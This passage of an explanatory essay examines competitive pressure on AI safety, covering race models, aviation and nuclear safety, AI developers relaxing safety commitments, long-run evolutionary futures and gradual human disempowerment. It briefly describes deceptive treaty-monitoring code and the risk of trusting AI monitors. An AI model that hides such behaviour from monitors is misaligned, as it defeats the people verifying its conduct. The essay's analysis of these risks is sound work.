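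"Welfare" in these comparisons means the developers' average earnings. At a risk of 20 per cent, two unsafe teams each earn 10 more than two safe ones. If each setback also cost the public more than 50 in the same units, the expected damage would exceed that gain, and regulation would help. The regulator also has to know the risk, and nobody knows it for advanced AI.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's traps depend on complete selfishness and might disappear if people were only 95 per cent selfish. Suppose this means that a team values its rival's earnings at 5 per cent of its own. If the rival is safe and the risk is 60 per cent, being safe is worth 52.5 to the team and being unsafe is worth 60, so it still cuts corners. It would choose to be safe only if the risk were above 65 per cent. A little goodwill can change a close decision, but it has little effect here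 because the prize is large.

### Why flying and nuclear power became safer

Boudry and Friederich cited aviation and nuclear power as industries that grew safer under competition. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that air passengers' risk of dying per boarding fell 39-fold worldwide, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Competition grew over the same period. In 1978, for example, the United States began letting airlines set their own fares and routes but kept its safety rules.

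Customers seem to have put less pressure on airlines to be safe than one might expect. In 1988 the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a serious crash cost an American airline's shareholders much less than it cost society. They also found little sign that passengers avoided an airline after a crash in the years before deregulation. Regulators, by contrast, must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, and official investigators publish the causes of crashes so that every airline can learn from them. A 1999 international convention also requires airlines to compensate victims up to a set amount, even if the airline was not at fault.

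The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when competition outpaces those controls. Boeing was trying to catch up with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators, who had approved the design, then grounded it for 20 months.

Nuclear power accidents have become rarer, but the worst ones account for most of the damage. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million had fallen to about one for every 330 years of reactor operation. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents in their data.

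Catherine Hausman tested the effect of competition more directly in 2014. About half of American reactors had passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while a safety problem keeps it shut. American reactor owners also have a stake in one another's safety, because the law makes all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than the plant's insurance covers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

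AI has few such arrangements. Investigators can usually work out why an aeroplane crashed, but it is harder to prove that a chatbot's advice caused a loss, and much of the harm may fall on people who never used the product. The aviation industry learned from many crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people, but a bad enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn. Some AI developers also believe they are in what the race model calls a short race, whereas airlines were in a long one, because being the first to fly an unsafe plane would not have won them the market for good.

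### What AI developers have done

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for managing severe risks from its models. Under a clause described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

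The condition about overall risk may restrain the company less than it seems. If one unsafe system already gives criminals most of the help they could want, a second adds little risk. Each developer in turn could then relax its safeguards and truthfully report that it had barely changed the overall risk.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell short. That commitment had been part of its first policy, published in 2023, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

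The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy attributes this change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic changed its rules in anticipation of being left behind.

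Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave as reasons that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without government help. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up on hard commitments. Anthropic's explanation and Zvi's objection can both be true. Rivals have little reason to trust a company's next commitment if the last one lapsed when it became hard to keep, but a pause by a single company might achieve little if its customers moved elsewhere.

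Competition also spread some precautions. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", and within months of its first policy OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. California, New York and the European Union later began to require large developers to publish such policies. OpenAI has since published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. When a law covers every large developer, complying with it no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage to the others, although governments may still worry about competitors abroad.

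Anthropic has kept some commitments that depend on what its rivals do. It aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the conditional strategy in the race model, except that Anthropic waits for evidence about its rivals before following the recommendations. This can work only if the companies can check one another's conduct.

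Competition law may make such cooperation harder, since an agreement to delay new products can also keep prices high. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. That month chatbot subscribers sued four developers, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. An exemption for sharing test results and accident reports would be less dangerous to customers than one that let companies agree on release dates.

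### Futures that nobody chooses

Philosophers and economists have asked where such competition might lead over thousands of years. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined digital minds that could copy and edit themselves. They might hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient software modules, until the economy was still productive but nobody in it was conscious. Or they might stay conscious but lose art, play and friendship, because minds that spent time on these would grow more slowly.

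Even a small difference in growth matters over long periods. Suppose one population reinvests everything and grows by 5 per cent a year, while another spends a tenth of what it could invest on pleasures and grows by 4.5 per cent. If they start equal, the first is 11 times the size of the second after 500 years and 118 times after 1,000. But the second has also grown enormously, and it disappears only if the first can take its resources or both need something that is running out. Bostrom thought that preventing such outcomes might require worldwide coordination to change which kinds of mind had the advantage.

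Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) applied similar reasoning to space. Colonists at the frontier descend from those who moved on fastest, so selection there favours speed over careful use of resources. Suppose habitable systems are 10 light years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light. Colonists who spend 100 years in each system advance one system every 120 years. Those who strip each system and leave after 10 years advance one system every 30 years, four times as fast. Property rights could remove this advantage, but someone would have to enforce them across the frontier.

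Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition. Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Gradually nearly everyone became a farmer, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

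Assadi considers three ways to avoid an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** One authority could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- **Strong coordination.** Independent states could agree on limits and enforce them. This would be easier if their moral views converged, for example because their disagreements turned out to be about facts.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a society can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. Remote islands once protected some hunter-gatherers in this way.

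If an evolutionary future is certain when there is no world government, no strong coordination and no defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Someone might put the chance of no world government at 60 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination given that at 60 per cent, and the chance of no defensive advantage given both at 70 per cent. The minimum is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25 per cent. If the three figures were equal, each would have to be about 21 per cent or lower to bring the minimum below 1 per cent.

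The assumption of certainty is open to doubt. Many countries continue to restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably puts them at a disadvantage. Assadi replies that modern societies have this freedom because they are rich and because technology changes too fast for selection to settle on the best practices for any one period. Both conditions could end. But competition might preserve much of what people want, as it does when firms need willing customers. The 25 per cent is therefore a minimum only for someone who accepts the assumption of certainty.

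Ways to escape this competition carry their own risks. A world government could become a tyranny with no foreign rivals to show its citizens that another way of life was possible. Coordination between independent groups looks safer, and it sometimes works. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. AI might help states coordinate similarly by monitoring treaties, but each side would have to trust the software. In a 2015 contest about nuclear inspections, the winner wrote harmless-looking code that would count objects with very little nuclear material as real warheads.

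### When institutions no longer need people

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system seeks power. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, who can strike, desert or leave. As AI takes over their work, this second source of influence weakens. Competition discourages any one company or state from holding back, because one that did would have to pay for human labour that its rivals no longer used.

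Suppose a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a fifth of its workers strike or emigrate, it loses 16 per cent of its revenue. If wage taxes supply only 10 per cent, it loses 2 per cent and can more easily ignore the workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that people's losses of influence can reinforce one another, because companies that depend less on people may use their wealth to obtain laws that reduce people's influence further.

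Some political scientists have seen a similar effect in states funded by oil, which can pay their soldiers and officials without taxing citizens much, but the evidence is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared after the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to run hospitals, staff the army and do most other work, and no state has yet been able to dispense with nearly all of its citizens' labour.

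Another objection is that people could live on income from shares or public funds and keep their votes. Pensioners already have considerable political power even though most no longer work. But that power depends on courts and governments continuing to honour their claims, and today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves.

AI systems that faithfully served their users might warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would make that loss of influence less likely, but a faithful assistant cannot stop its user's employer from automating the user's job, and competing companies would have faithful assistants too. Taxing AI companies could keep people prosperous, but it would also make the state depend on those companies for revenue.
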